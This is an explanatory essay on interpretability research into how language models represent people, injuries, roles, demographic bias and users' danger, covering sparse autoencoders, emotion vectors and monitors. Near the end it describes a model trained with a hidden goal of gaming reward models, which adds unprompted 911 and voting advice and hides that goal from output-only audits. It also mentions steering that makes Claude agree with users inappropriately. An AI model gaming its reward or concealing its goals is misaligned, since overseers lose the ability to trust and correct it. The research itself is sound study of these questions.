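| 4M/1456596 | Albert Einstein | A documentary about his preserved brain | His thought experiments |
| 4M/2060539 | Abraham Lincoln | None | His freeing of the slaves |

These examples show that a person's feature can be active in text about that person's death, but not that the model connects the two. The researchers ranked passages by the strength of the Thatcher feature, and both a death announcement and a comment about her voters rank high because they are about Thatcher. The researchers don't list the other features active in these passages, so we can't tell whether a death feature was also active.

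One probably was, since death is such a common subject. But both features would presumably also be active on a sentence in which Thatcher writes to a soldier's widow, where the person who died is the soldier. By contrast, none of Lincoln's five examples mentions his assassination.

Most people, including most hospital patients, have no feature of their own, because by the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, only names that come up often enough are likely to get one. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. Steering with these features could make the model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. Such a feature can distinguish Thatcher from an unknown patient, but not two unknown patients from each other.

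### Kobe Bryant's team and John's mood

Two experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet give causal evidence about features for a person. In one, the model was asked to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were those for Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

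All five features are in the same layer, and activations in one layer of a transformer can affect only later layers. The features therefore can't form a chain in which the person's feature activates the one for his team, which then activates those for the state and its capital. The Bryant feature, for example, can't have activated the Lakers feature, so the model must have identified the team in earlier layers. The experiment shows only that each feature contributed to the answer.

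The researchers also asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and enemies, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The model therefore doesn't use everything it associates with Bryant for every question about him.

The other experiment is closer to injury because it concerns how somebody feels. John says he wants to be alone right now, and the model completes "John feels" with "sad". The two features that contributed most to "sad" over "happy" were one for needing to be alone, 1M/22623, and the sadness feature, 1M/781220. Some of the most active features were less informative, such as one for the word "alone", which fits the weak correlation between activation strength and effect on these two prompts.

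John is the only person in his prompt, so a sadness feature not tied to any particular person would produce the same answer. A harder test would add Mary, who has just been offered a job she wanted. Setting the sadness feature to zero should then change the model's answer about John without changing its answer about Mary.

### The same test for an injury

An injury version could start with "Ben landed badly and heard his shin crack. Ben feels" and compare "pain" with "happy" as the next word. If features for fractures and pain had the largest effects, the model would have inferred an injury that isn't named in the text. For a famous person, the prompt could be a question about what kind of aircraft Kobe Bryant died in. The Bryant feature and a death feature might both contribute to the answer "helicopter", but the death feature should have little effect on the answer to the question about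 his team's rival.

Templeton and colleagues report no such test for an injury or a death. In a similar test for illness, suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed which symptom the model asked about.

Even a successful test with Bryant wouldn't show how a model connects Ben to his broken leg. During training, the model learned which team Bryant played for and how he died, and it stores these facts in its weights. Ben's broken leg is mentioned only in the prompt, and Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model has to represent this kind of connection in its activations.

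### Who broke the leg

As in the example of Alice and Bob bandaging each other's arms, the sentences "Anna drove Ben to hospital after he broke his leg" and "Ben drove Anna to hospital after she broke her leg" could activate the same features, apart from those for "he" and "she".

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a scene in which a duck and a capybara are together, one sitting on the other. If a model represents the scene by adding a duck direction to a capybara direction, the result is the same whichever animal is on top, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

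A network can get around this by transforming each direction before adding. Let x stand for the driver and y for the injured person. The combined representation is

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed transformations, one for each role. As an example with invented values, let Anna be (1, 0) and Ben be (0, 1). A copies a person's two numbers into the first two of four places, and B copies them into the last two.

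| Who drives whom | x + y | Ax + By |
|---|---|---|
| Anna drives Ben | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Ben drives Anna | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The transformed sum keeps the difference that the plain sum loses. Real models wouldn't need separate places for each role, because almost any two transformations produce nearly perpendicular directions in a space with many dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder trained on such activations could learn separate features for Anna driving, Anna injured, Ben driving and Ben injured. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features. A catalog might label both Anna features "Anna", and someone who turned one down might not expect the other to stay active. When they wrote, it was an open question whether real networks produce echo features this way.

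### Tags for people and their injuries

A model also has a separate activation for each token, so it can mark "Ben" and "leg" as belonging together. If it uses the tags from Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments, the activation at "leg" would contain a direction for the fracture and the same tag as the activation at "Ben". When Feng and Steinhardt edited the position information so that the model processed two people's activations as if they had swapped places in the text, the answers barely changed. This suggests that the model matches tags instead of looking up each word's position. Tags taken from one task also worked in others, and every sufficiently large model in two families used them, but in one question-answering task the models used a different mechanism.

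This suggests that a sparse autoencoder would have one feature for the fracture and perhaps another for the tag. The tag feature would be hard to label, because it would fire on Ben in this sentence and on a country or a box in other texts. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such features may have no interpretation in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that a small part of the activations encodes the order in which people and properties appear, and that this part is crucial to binding. Such a feature might be labeled "second item mentioned", so a search for injury features would miss it.

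Order alone doesn't reliably explain how models match people with their attributes in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested nine models on texts with up to 20 pairs, such as people and the foods they love. For pairs in the middle of a list of 20, position explained only about 20 percent of one Gemma model's behavior. The models also used the name in the question to find what went with it, and a pointer that led directly to the answer. A calculation combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' outputs with 95 percent agreement. In a report on a bus crash with 20 casualties, swapping the order tags of the tenth and eleventh passengers would therefore probably fail to swap their injuries.

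Information about who was injured may also be spread across many tokens. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for changing the subject of a sentence from "spy" to "astronaut" inside GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. It subtracts a vector for "spy" as subject and adds one for "astronaut" at every token from the noun onward, on the hypothesis that all of these tokens encode the subject. A sparse autoencoder that reads one token at a time could find information about Ben at many tokens without finding his injury recorded at any one of them.

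### Who did what to whom

In the hospital sentence, a model could guess that the passenger is the patient because people with broken legs rarely drive. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* by using events in which either person could plausibly play either role.

Researchers compared the activation for each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with the activations for two variants. One variant, "The author was saved by the lawyer", means the same thing, and the other, "The author saved the lawyer", reverses the roles. In all four models tested, the original's activation was more similar to that of the reversed sentence. People who rated the same pairs judged the sentence with the same meaning to be more similar.

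The models were already old at the time, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. Overall similarity is also a coarse measure, because grammar could affect thousands of numbers in the activation while the roles depend on a few. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another. They trained a classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same giver, and found little evidence that the activations contained this information.

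I think this result is weaker than it looks. The classifier was linear, and its input was the difference between the two sentences' activations. If one direction has the value +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives, the difference is 0 when the givers match and either +2 or −2 when they don't. A linear classifier has a single cutoff, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. It could therefore miss the roles even if the model represented them perfectly. The researchers also tried joining the two activations end to end, but that doesn't solve the problem.

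Denning and colleagues did find role information in some of the attention heads of BERT, the only model in which they could run that test. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream doesn't take their attention patterns as input.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found neurons in very small models that respond to the person performing an action. Removing them hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones, so a unit that responds to a role may not help the model track that role.

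*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for roles in a part of the models' activity that it calls the "verbalizable workspace". Interventions there had no effect on how the models assigned roles, but in two of the three models, pushing along the same directions changed what the model wrote about roles. The experiment included checks that detect a causal effect when one exists, so a faulty method is unlikely to explain the lack of effect on role assignment. If the same is true of injuries, turning up a "victim" feature could make a model write about victims without affecting how it works out who the victim is.

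### Can one feature hold a person and a role?

In one narrow setting, single features seemed to combine a name with a role. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used standard sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A dictionary of 1,024 features, trained on 2,000 such prompts, contained some that were much more active when a particular name was the recipient than when it was the giver.

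The paper notes that researchers would, by the usual standards, report these as features for "Mary is the recipient". But the autoencoder read the activation at the end of the prompt, where the next word is also the recipient's name. The features could therefore mean "say Mary", like the "say smile" feature that changed Claude's drawings. Ending the prompt with a question about who gave the drink would distinguish the two explanations. The dictionary was also trained only on sentences of this kind, so one trained on general text might have no such features.

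General dictionaries may contain combined features for a different reason. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when a color and a shape often occur together, an autoencoder can use fewer active features by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". The same applies to people and injuries. If "soldier" is (1, 0), "wounded" is (0, 1), and a passage contains both, two separate features at strength 1 add 2λ to the loss under the L1 penalty. A single "wounded soldier" feature in the direction (1, 1) adds only about 1.41λ, because the length of (1, 1) is about 1.41.

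A feature for wounded soldiers represents a combination that is common in the training text, which can look like binding between the injury and a particular person. It might fire just as strongly on "The soldier carried the wounded child", in which the soldier is unhurt. Training also would not favor a feature for an injury that appears in only one sentence, such as Ben's broken leg.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar factors, mainly because the learned directions are substantially wrong. If most of the wounded people in a dictionary's training data are soldiers, the dictionary may therefore represent a wounded librarian badly, even if injuries and librarians are each common in the data.

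### A patient's gender

Medical studies have examined links between illness and kinds of people, which are easier to test than links to one person. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo-7B write short case descriptions. In those about multiple sclerosis, 94 percent of the patients were female, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the United States.

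To find where the model represents gender, the researchers copied the MLP's output at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" into the prompt for a case description. They used no sparse autoencoder. They scored each layer and token by

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the change and p* the probability after it. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, for instance, the score is 0.5, since the change covers half the distance to certainty. The effect was concentrated at the end of the condition's name in layer 18. Copying the activation there at double strength made every patient male, and in the example they print, the patient still has multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes.

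The activation for "prostate" worked as well as the one for "Male". In sentences about nurses and secretaries, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases at the first strength the researchers chose. The model's representation of a disease therefore includes information about who gets it, and this information affects what the model writes. This causal link between an illness and a category of people comes from general knowledge, so it would be present whichever man in a text had prostate cancer, and perhaps even if the text said that nobody did.

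The link can also affect medical judgments. The team took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that indicated gender, and copied in an activation for "Female" or "Male". On average, OLMo was 3.5 percentage points more likely to label the patient at risk of depression with the "Female" activation. The gap for race was 8.25 points, with Black patients rated at higher risk than white patients, but it varied a lot with the wording of the question. Information about race was also more spread out across the model than information about gender, and harder to change.

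### Race, gunshot wounds and pain

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. They ran hospital discharge notes through two chat versions of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mention race.

The existing labels were of little use on this text. One feature labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart valve replacements, and one labeled as highway development fired on words such as "bypass". The researchers had a language model relabel the features using the notes.

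In each model, the feature most predictive of race fired on mentions of Black or African American identity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. The 2B model's feature also fired on two pregnancy complications that are more common among Black patients, and on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. This feature connects an injury to a group of people, but its activation on "gunshot wound" is not reliable evidence of the race of the person who was shot.

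Steering showed that the feature affects the model's judgments. When Ahsan and Wallace turned it up, the share of patients the model classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Turning up features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The sizes of these changes are probably inflated, because they chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes", so the contrast between the groups is more informative. The model's written explanations never gave race as a reason.

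When the 2B model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88 percent were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced this to 46 percent, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent. But on tasks with realistic patient notes, removing race features had almost no effect.

One of these tasks may be the closest published counterpart to an injury version of the Bryant experiment. The models read about patients in pain, all of whom should get medication, and decided whether to give it. The 9B model leaned slightly against medication when the text described the patient as Black, while the 2B model leaned the other way. Removing the race features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 0.3 percent. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with medical concepts in longer texts. They didn't remove features for pain, so the experiment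 can't show whether a pain feature drives the decision or whose pain it represents.

Researchers could test that directly with discharge notes, which often describe more than one person's health. A note may record that the patient has a broken hip and that the patient's father died of a heart attack. Researchers could swap the tags for the patient and the father, as Feng and Steinhardt did for Alice and Bob, and ask the model who needs surgery. If the answer changed from the patient to the father while the heart attack and hip fracture features stayed equally active, the features would represent the conditions and the tags would link them to people.

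## How a model represents danger to the user's body

A message to a chatbot may say very little about the user. Someone who has taken too many painkillers might mention it only briefly in a cheerful request for something else. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on messages like this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Their evidence about bodily danger is indirect because they measured emotions rather than injuries and didn't use a sparse autoencoder for this test.

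### Making an emotion vector

The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through behavior, dialogue and physical sensations.

The team then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream activations over each story, starting at the 50th token. If m(e) is the average for emotion e and m is the average across all the emotions, the vector for e is

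v(e) = m(e) − m

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The team also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionless dialogues. For example, suppose activations average (3, 4) on the "afraid" stories and (2, 3) on all the stories. Subtracting gives (1, 1). If activations on emotionless dialogues vary mostly in the second number, removing that direction leaves (1, 0).

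The researchers picked the emotions for these vectors in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features emerge from training and are labeled afterward. The method also doesn't require the vectors to rebuild the activation or to be inactive on most tokens. An emotion vector can have a negative strength. On an activation of (−2, 5), the "afraid" vector above has a strength of −2, while ReLU would set a negative value for a sparse autoencoder feature to zero.

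The stories often describe bodily sensations. In those for "afraid", a chest feels tight and fingers go numb, so the "afraid" vector might respond slightly to a tight chest after a hard workout. Steering also connects the emotions to physical danger. When the researchers added the "afraid" vector while Claude described how an unnamed man felt, Claude wrote about someone who couldn't move or breathe properly. With the "desperate" vector, it described a man threatening suicide. The paper includes only one such completion per emotion, so these examples are weak evidence of how often steering produces such descriptions.

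### The overdose test

To check that the vectors respond to meaning, the team wrote messages in which only a number changed, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". An overdose of Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), can destroy the liver. The team measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. As the dose became dangerous, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell.

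No word in the message refers to danger, so the vectors can't depend on words such as "overdose" or "poison". Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a plain-language account from a Stanford laboratory, says the change occurred when the dose became unsafe. A jump near the safe limit would be better evidence than a steady rise, which could come from the size of the number alone. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track the message's meaning rather than its surface features. That conclusion would be safer with a test that has a large number but a harmless amount, such as "I just ate 8,000 mg of sugar" (about two teaspoons).

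In a second version of the test, a happy user has just taken Tylenol, is free of pain and wants help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal for an adult, or 8,000 mg, which the researchers call life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" vector at the digit that differs between the two doses. In later layers, the vector was stronger for the larger dose, and the gap was widest just before the reply.

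The user is equally cheerful in both cases, so the vector doesn't just reflect the user's mood. Some of the difference also appeared within the user's message, after the mention of the dose. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

### What the rise in fear could mean

At least three explanations fit these results. The model may represent danger to this particular user. It may represent a large dose as alarming in any text, whoever takes it. Or it may be about to produce a worried reply, in which case the vector represents the tone of that reply more than any harm to the body.

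There is good evidence that the last of these plays a part. The team wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those a reply would likely express. Two concern the user's body. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. In the other, the user plans to drive all night after more than 24 hours without sleep.

Across these messages, the vectors' strengths at the colon had a correlation of only 0.11 with their strengths at the end of the user's text, but 0.87 with their average strengths over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply. Strengths at the colon therefore seem useful for predicting the reply but poor for measuring the user's condition. The "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages, including one about edible honey from Egyptian tombs, so a rise in that vector isn't evidence that Claude has detected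 harm.

Preparation for the reply is a less convincing explanation for the difference during the user's message, but it remains possible because the model has learned from many conversations that a reply will follow. The paper doesn't report the following controls, which would distinguish the three explanations. Each cell gives the prediction for the "afraid" vector at the colon, compared with a harmless version of the same message.

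| Message | Danger to this user | Large doses alarming in any text | Worried reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user took 8,000 mg | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The user's neighbor took 8,000 mg, and the user asks what to do | No change | Rises | Rises |
| A character in the user's novel takes 8,000 mg, and the user wants the spelling checked | No change | Rises | No change |
| The user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency | No change | No change | Rises |

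The last message is similar to one of the eight the team used, and Claude replied that it was concerned. The explanations aren't mutually exclusive, so the real results might reflect a mixture of them. For example, if the novel produced a third of the original rise, a general association with large doses could explain about a third of that rise.

The novel is the most informative control for a chatbot's developer because thriller writers and people in danger can send nearly the same sentence, and an alarm that responds equally to both would produce many false warnings. Researchers outside Anthropic could run these tests on an open model. *Gemotions*, a full-scale replication of the study on Google's Gemma4-31B, has generated 171,000 stories for the same 171 emotions and completed its steering experiments.

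### The current speaker and the other one

The second part of the paper asks whose emotion a vector represents. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then computed separate vectors for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking:

| | During the user's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
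| User's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two "current speaker" vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors. But a "current speaker" vector and an "other speaker" vector computed from the same turns were nearly perpendicular. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker's fear from the other speaker's fear. The results were similar when the team replaced the user and the assistant with two people with ordinary names.

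The study found no vector specific to the user's fear, though the researchers can't rule one out. The vectors from the stories, including those used in the overdose test, are closer to the "current speaker" kind. The assistant is about to speak at the colon, which is another reason to connect the rise in fear there with the reply. Measuring the "other speaker" vector for fear at the same token would test more directly whether the model represents the user as frightened. It still wouldn't test whether the model represents danger, since the user in the second overdose message is in danger without being afraid.

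Steering Claude with an "other speaker" vector produced something like a reaction to that person. When the team gave Claude only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added the vector for a frightened speaker, Claude replied that the user was safe and should look around. When they added the vector for an angry speaker, Claude apologized. Some of the other outputs were garbled, so the vectors may have been too strong for a reliable test.

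The directions of these vectors suggest that they mix perception of the other speaker's emotion with a response to it. The "current speaker" vectors closest to "the other speaker is afraid" were "valiant" (cosine similarity 0.27) and "paranoid" (0.25), while "afraid" scored 0.21. These similarities are all low, but they fit a combination of protecting a frightened person and sharing the fear.

Neither kind of vector covers the case of a parent writing about a child's overdose, because the child isn't speaking. The closest evidence comes from 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. This is a form of binding that works for people who are only mentioned. A similar test for injuries could use a text in which Maya has taken 8,000 mg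 of Tylenol and Leo has taken 500 mg, and check whether "afraid" rises at "her" but not at "him".

### No running record of the user's condition

The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, not any one person's state over time. Suppose a user mentions the 8,000 mg, receives a warning, and then asks for a soup recipe. The "afraid" vector could fall to its usual level while Claude lists the vegetables, even though the user's liver is in as much danger as before.

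The model can still use attention to retrieve the information from the earlier message, much as the vectors for the 16 pairs of people became active again at a later mention. But a monitor that reads only the current token could miss it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using the vectors to monitor models for extreme emotions such as desperation or anger. A monitor for a user's safety would also need to keep a record of earlier warnings.

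The team also looked for a more lasting signal. They trained a classifier to recognize which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which the speaker expressed the emotion, hid it, or discussed a neutral topic. The classifier was right 76 percent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 percent of the time when the speaker discussed a neutral topic, compared with 6.7 percent for random guessing.

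The researchers doubted that those scores reflect a persistent state, because the passages in ordinary documents that most strongly activated the classifier's directions contained little discernible emotion. They suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that the method can't detect.

### Hunger, fatigue and pain

Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also represent hunger, fatigue, physical discomfort and disorientation. They didn't study these concepts as a group because they were interested in how such concepts affect the assistant's behavior, and chatbots rarely express them outside role-play. Users, however, often mention hunger and pain.

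The list of 171 words includes some that can describe bodily states, such as "tired", "sleepy", "worn out" and "disoriented", but none for hunger or nausea. The closest to physical pain is "hurt", but its vector seems to represent hurt feelings, because when the team sorted the vectors into ten clusters, it was grouped with "heartbroken", "humiliated" and "lonely". "Tired" and "worn out" were grouped with "bored" and "depressed", so even the fatigue vectors may represent low mood as much as a need for sleep.

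The researchers note that the same method would work for other concepts, including physical soreness. Someone could write stories about people with a sprained ankle or low blood sugar, ban the obvious words, and average the activations to get a "pain" vector. They could then run the overdose test on this vector alongside the "afraid" vector. In the happy version of the test, the user has no pain but is in great danger at the larger dose, so the pain vector should stay low at both doses while a danger vector should rise at the larger one.

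### Users who hide their distress

People often play down their symptoms, as in the message about chest pains. A second set of vectors from the emotion study could be useful in such cases. The team generated dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion and displays another, such as a desperate employee who calmly discusses a lost promotion. The vectors for the hidden emotion were active when a situation implied an emotion that the speaker didn't express. The vector for hidden anger, for example, was active when people insisted that they weren't angry.

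The paper calls these "emotion deflection" vectors. Steering with the one for fear made a character facing a death threat deny being afraid. These vectors have little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, so a monitor that uses only the ordinary "afraid" vector could miss a frightened person who claims to be fine. The paper doesn't report how the fear deflection vector responds to the chest-pain message.

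In another example from the study, a user who may be ill sends a message that mixes technical terms in ways that make no sense. Claude considers in its written reasoning whether the user is confused or has disorganized thinking. The "afraid" vector is active during this reasoning, and the "loving" vector becomes active where Claude plans to be patient and helpful. The example comes from the transcripts with the strongest activations, so it can't show how often the model reacts this way.

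Published work on sparse autoencoder features for suicidal users seems scarce. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models that detect suicidal thoughts and examines how they represent topics. It cautions that a learned feature may still mix several signals. A feature that responds to both suicide and a related topic such as childhood abuse could flag a survivor who is in no present danger. The feature would also need testing on sentences that mention dying but don't suggest the writer is at risk, such as "My brother wants to die" and "I'm dying to see that film".

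Studies of medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) cover a wider range of emergencies, but the features they examine are often less specific than their names suggest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues chose features that were active on medical text and mostly inactive on other text, so a feature could respond as strongly to a mild rash as to a heart attack. Their evidence that the models represented urgency came from separate classifiers trained to recognize the 28 of 60 cases in which emergency care was an acceptable answer.

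The hazard features found by Basu and colleagues may not be specific to bodily harm. A physician wrote 132 of the study's 144 hazardous cases, and 21 of those concern privacy. Only two concern suicide risk, two are cardiac emergencies and four are overdoses in children. A feature that is stronger on hazardous cases overall could therefore represent many kinds of trouble, including a relative asking to see someone else's records. Comparing each feature's strength on the overdose and privacy cases would show whether any of them is more specific than that.

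### Does steering improve the advice?

Steering a model with emotion vectors can make its advice worse. In one example from the study, a user believes their paintings predict disasters and is now scared to paint. Claude's normal reply was polite and skeptical, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When the researchers steered toward "loving", Claude encouraged the belief and called the paintings a gift. When they steered away from "calm", it swore at the user, diagnosed psychosis and demanded an immediate visit to a psychiatrist.

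Across a larger set of conversations, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" again made Claude more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while steering toward "afraid", "angry" or "desperate" made it harsher. Steering toward "afraid" is therefore a doubtful way to protect a user who has taken an overdose, since it might make the warning more urgent but the assistant less helpful. The overdose experiment involved no steering, so it can't show whether the "afraid" vector contributes to the warning.

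Steering sparse autoencoder features has done no better in triage. When Basu and colleagues steered hazard features in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model still missed all 79 hazards it had missed before, even at double strength. Steering random features had no effect either. The researchers think later layers may compensate for a change in one layer, but their small dictionary could also explain the result.

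They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose makers built 33,732 labeled medical concepts into it. Its concepts have assigned meanings, so a wrong label is a less likely reason for failure. These are the results of setting concepts to zero on the physician's cases:

| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
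| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Oddly, removing hazard concepts corrected 17 cases in which the model had missed a hazard. Removing random concepts corrected even more, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model rather than from what the concepts mean. Without the random control, the 17 corrections might have looked like a success.

The researchers' scoring may also be part of the problem. Their program searched each answer for keywords and could miss advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". An improved program raised the measured share of hazards that Qwen detected from 45 to 73 percent, which narrows the gap to the classifier's score of 98.2 from 53 points to about 25. Many of the answers behind the 79 "missed" hazards may therefore have needed no correction.

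Basu and colleagues suggest using a classifier as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a human. This seems more promising than steering, because the classifiers already distinguish hazardous from harmless cases well and a false alarm wouldn't alter the model's answer. The monitor would still need a test on real messages, since only 12 of the 200 real patient messages in the study involved a hazard.

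### Emergency features without an emergency

Features for emergencies can also be active when nobody is hurt. The Anthropic study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's diagnoses also covers a model that the company had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. One of these was a preference for answers about law that recommend calling 911.

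When a user asked this model to name some top law schools, it listed five and then added that anyone who witnesses a crime should call 911. An attribution graph for the start of that addition showed that features for the reward models' flaws, together with features for law, activated features for reporting suspicious activity or medical emergencies to the authorities. They also activated features for voting, because another supposed flaw was a preference for answers that encourage people to vote.

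The researchers sampled 50 continuations after the list of schools, of which 21 mentioned 911 and 28 encouraged voting. When they suppressed the features for the reward models' flaws, these counts fell to 3 and 0. This is good causal evidence that the hidden goal produced the emergency advice. Someone who saw only the active emergency features might have concluded that the model had detected a threat to the user.

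Anthropic has since described another model that exploits reward model biases, and tests that examined only its outputs failed to reveal this goal. The company found a relevant feature inside the model but isn't sure the feature would have helped auditors discover the goal. An emergency feature that activates in a conversation about law schools could be a useful clue to such a goal because it is unrelated to the user's situation.

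Questions about the assistant itself can activate features that seem to be about people or death. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself in 2024, features for robots, ghosts and emotions were active. The training text could easily explain the connection, since stories about artificial minds often involve robots with feelings, and a ghost is a familiar example of a mind without a body. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about being replaced, it compared its retirement with human death. A death feature might well be active in that reply, although nobody in these conversations had died.

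One way to reduce such false alarms is to compare a feature with its usual level. For part of the emotion study, the team expressed each vector's strength a as

z = (a − average) / standard deviation

with the average and standard deviation taken from more than 6,000 transcripts. If an emergency feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in ordinary chats (invented numbers), a strength of 2.5 gives z = 1, which is unremarkable, while a strength of 5 gives z = 6.

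This would discount features that are active whenever the assistant speaks, but not the emergency features in the conversation about law schools, which depended on the subject. For those, it would help to check where they first became active. A message about an overdose should activate them while the model is reading it, but a question about law schools should not activate them until the model is about to mention 911.
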